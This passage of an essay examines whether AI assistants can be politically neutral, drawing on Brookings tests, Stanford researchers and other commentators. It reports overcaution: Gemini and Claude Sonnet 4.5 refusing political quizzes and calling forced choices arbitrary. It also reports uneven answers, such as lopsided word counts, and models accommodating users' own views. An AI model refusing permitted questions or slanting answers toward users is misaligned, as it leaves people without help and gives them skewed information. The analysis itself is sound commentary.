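Even an answer with no slant in its wording may have political effects. Schaul reports that many scholars consider neutrality impossible because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Suppose a state has the death penalty and a campaigner asks an assistant whether to abolish it. If the assistant replies that both sides have good arguments, it gives the campaigner no reason to press for change, and the law stays as it is. In a state without the death penalty, the same reply would favour the opposite policy.

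Brookings cites Stanford researchers who argued in June 2025 that perfect neutrality is impossible because training data contains biases, users bring political signals into the conversation, and moderate positions are political perspectives too. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, for example by declining political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, or labelling slanted answers as slanted.

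In the Brookings test, Gemini kept refusing to answer the quizzes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did pick an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. Refusing avoids endorsing a side, but a model that refuses unevenly can still favour someone, as the Oversight Board's results on political criticism showed.

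Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one value people care about. She worries more about answers that harm vulnerable people, and she wants companies to disclose the values behind their models so that users know what they are using. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible and let users personalise it, because people disagree about what neutral means. Personalisation would give each user answers closer to their own idea of balance, but it would risk the accommodation that Timoneda measured.

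Treating declining as a position is unhelpful when measuring how often models take a stance, because every answer would then count as a stance and every model would score 100 percent. It makes more sense to separate a position on the death penalty from a policy on how an assistant should discuss it. A developer that trains its model to decline has adopted such a policy, and critics can fairly ask whom it benefits. But that question does not justify giving opponents 32 words and supporters 8, an imbalance the developer could correct without taking a view on executions.
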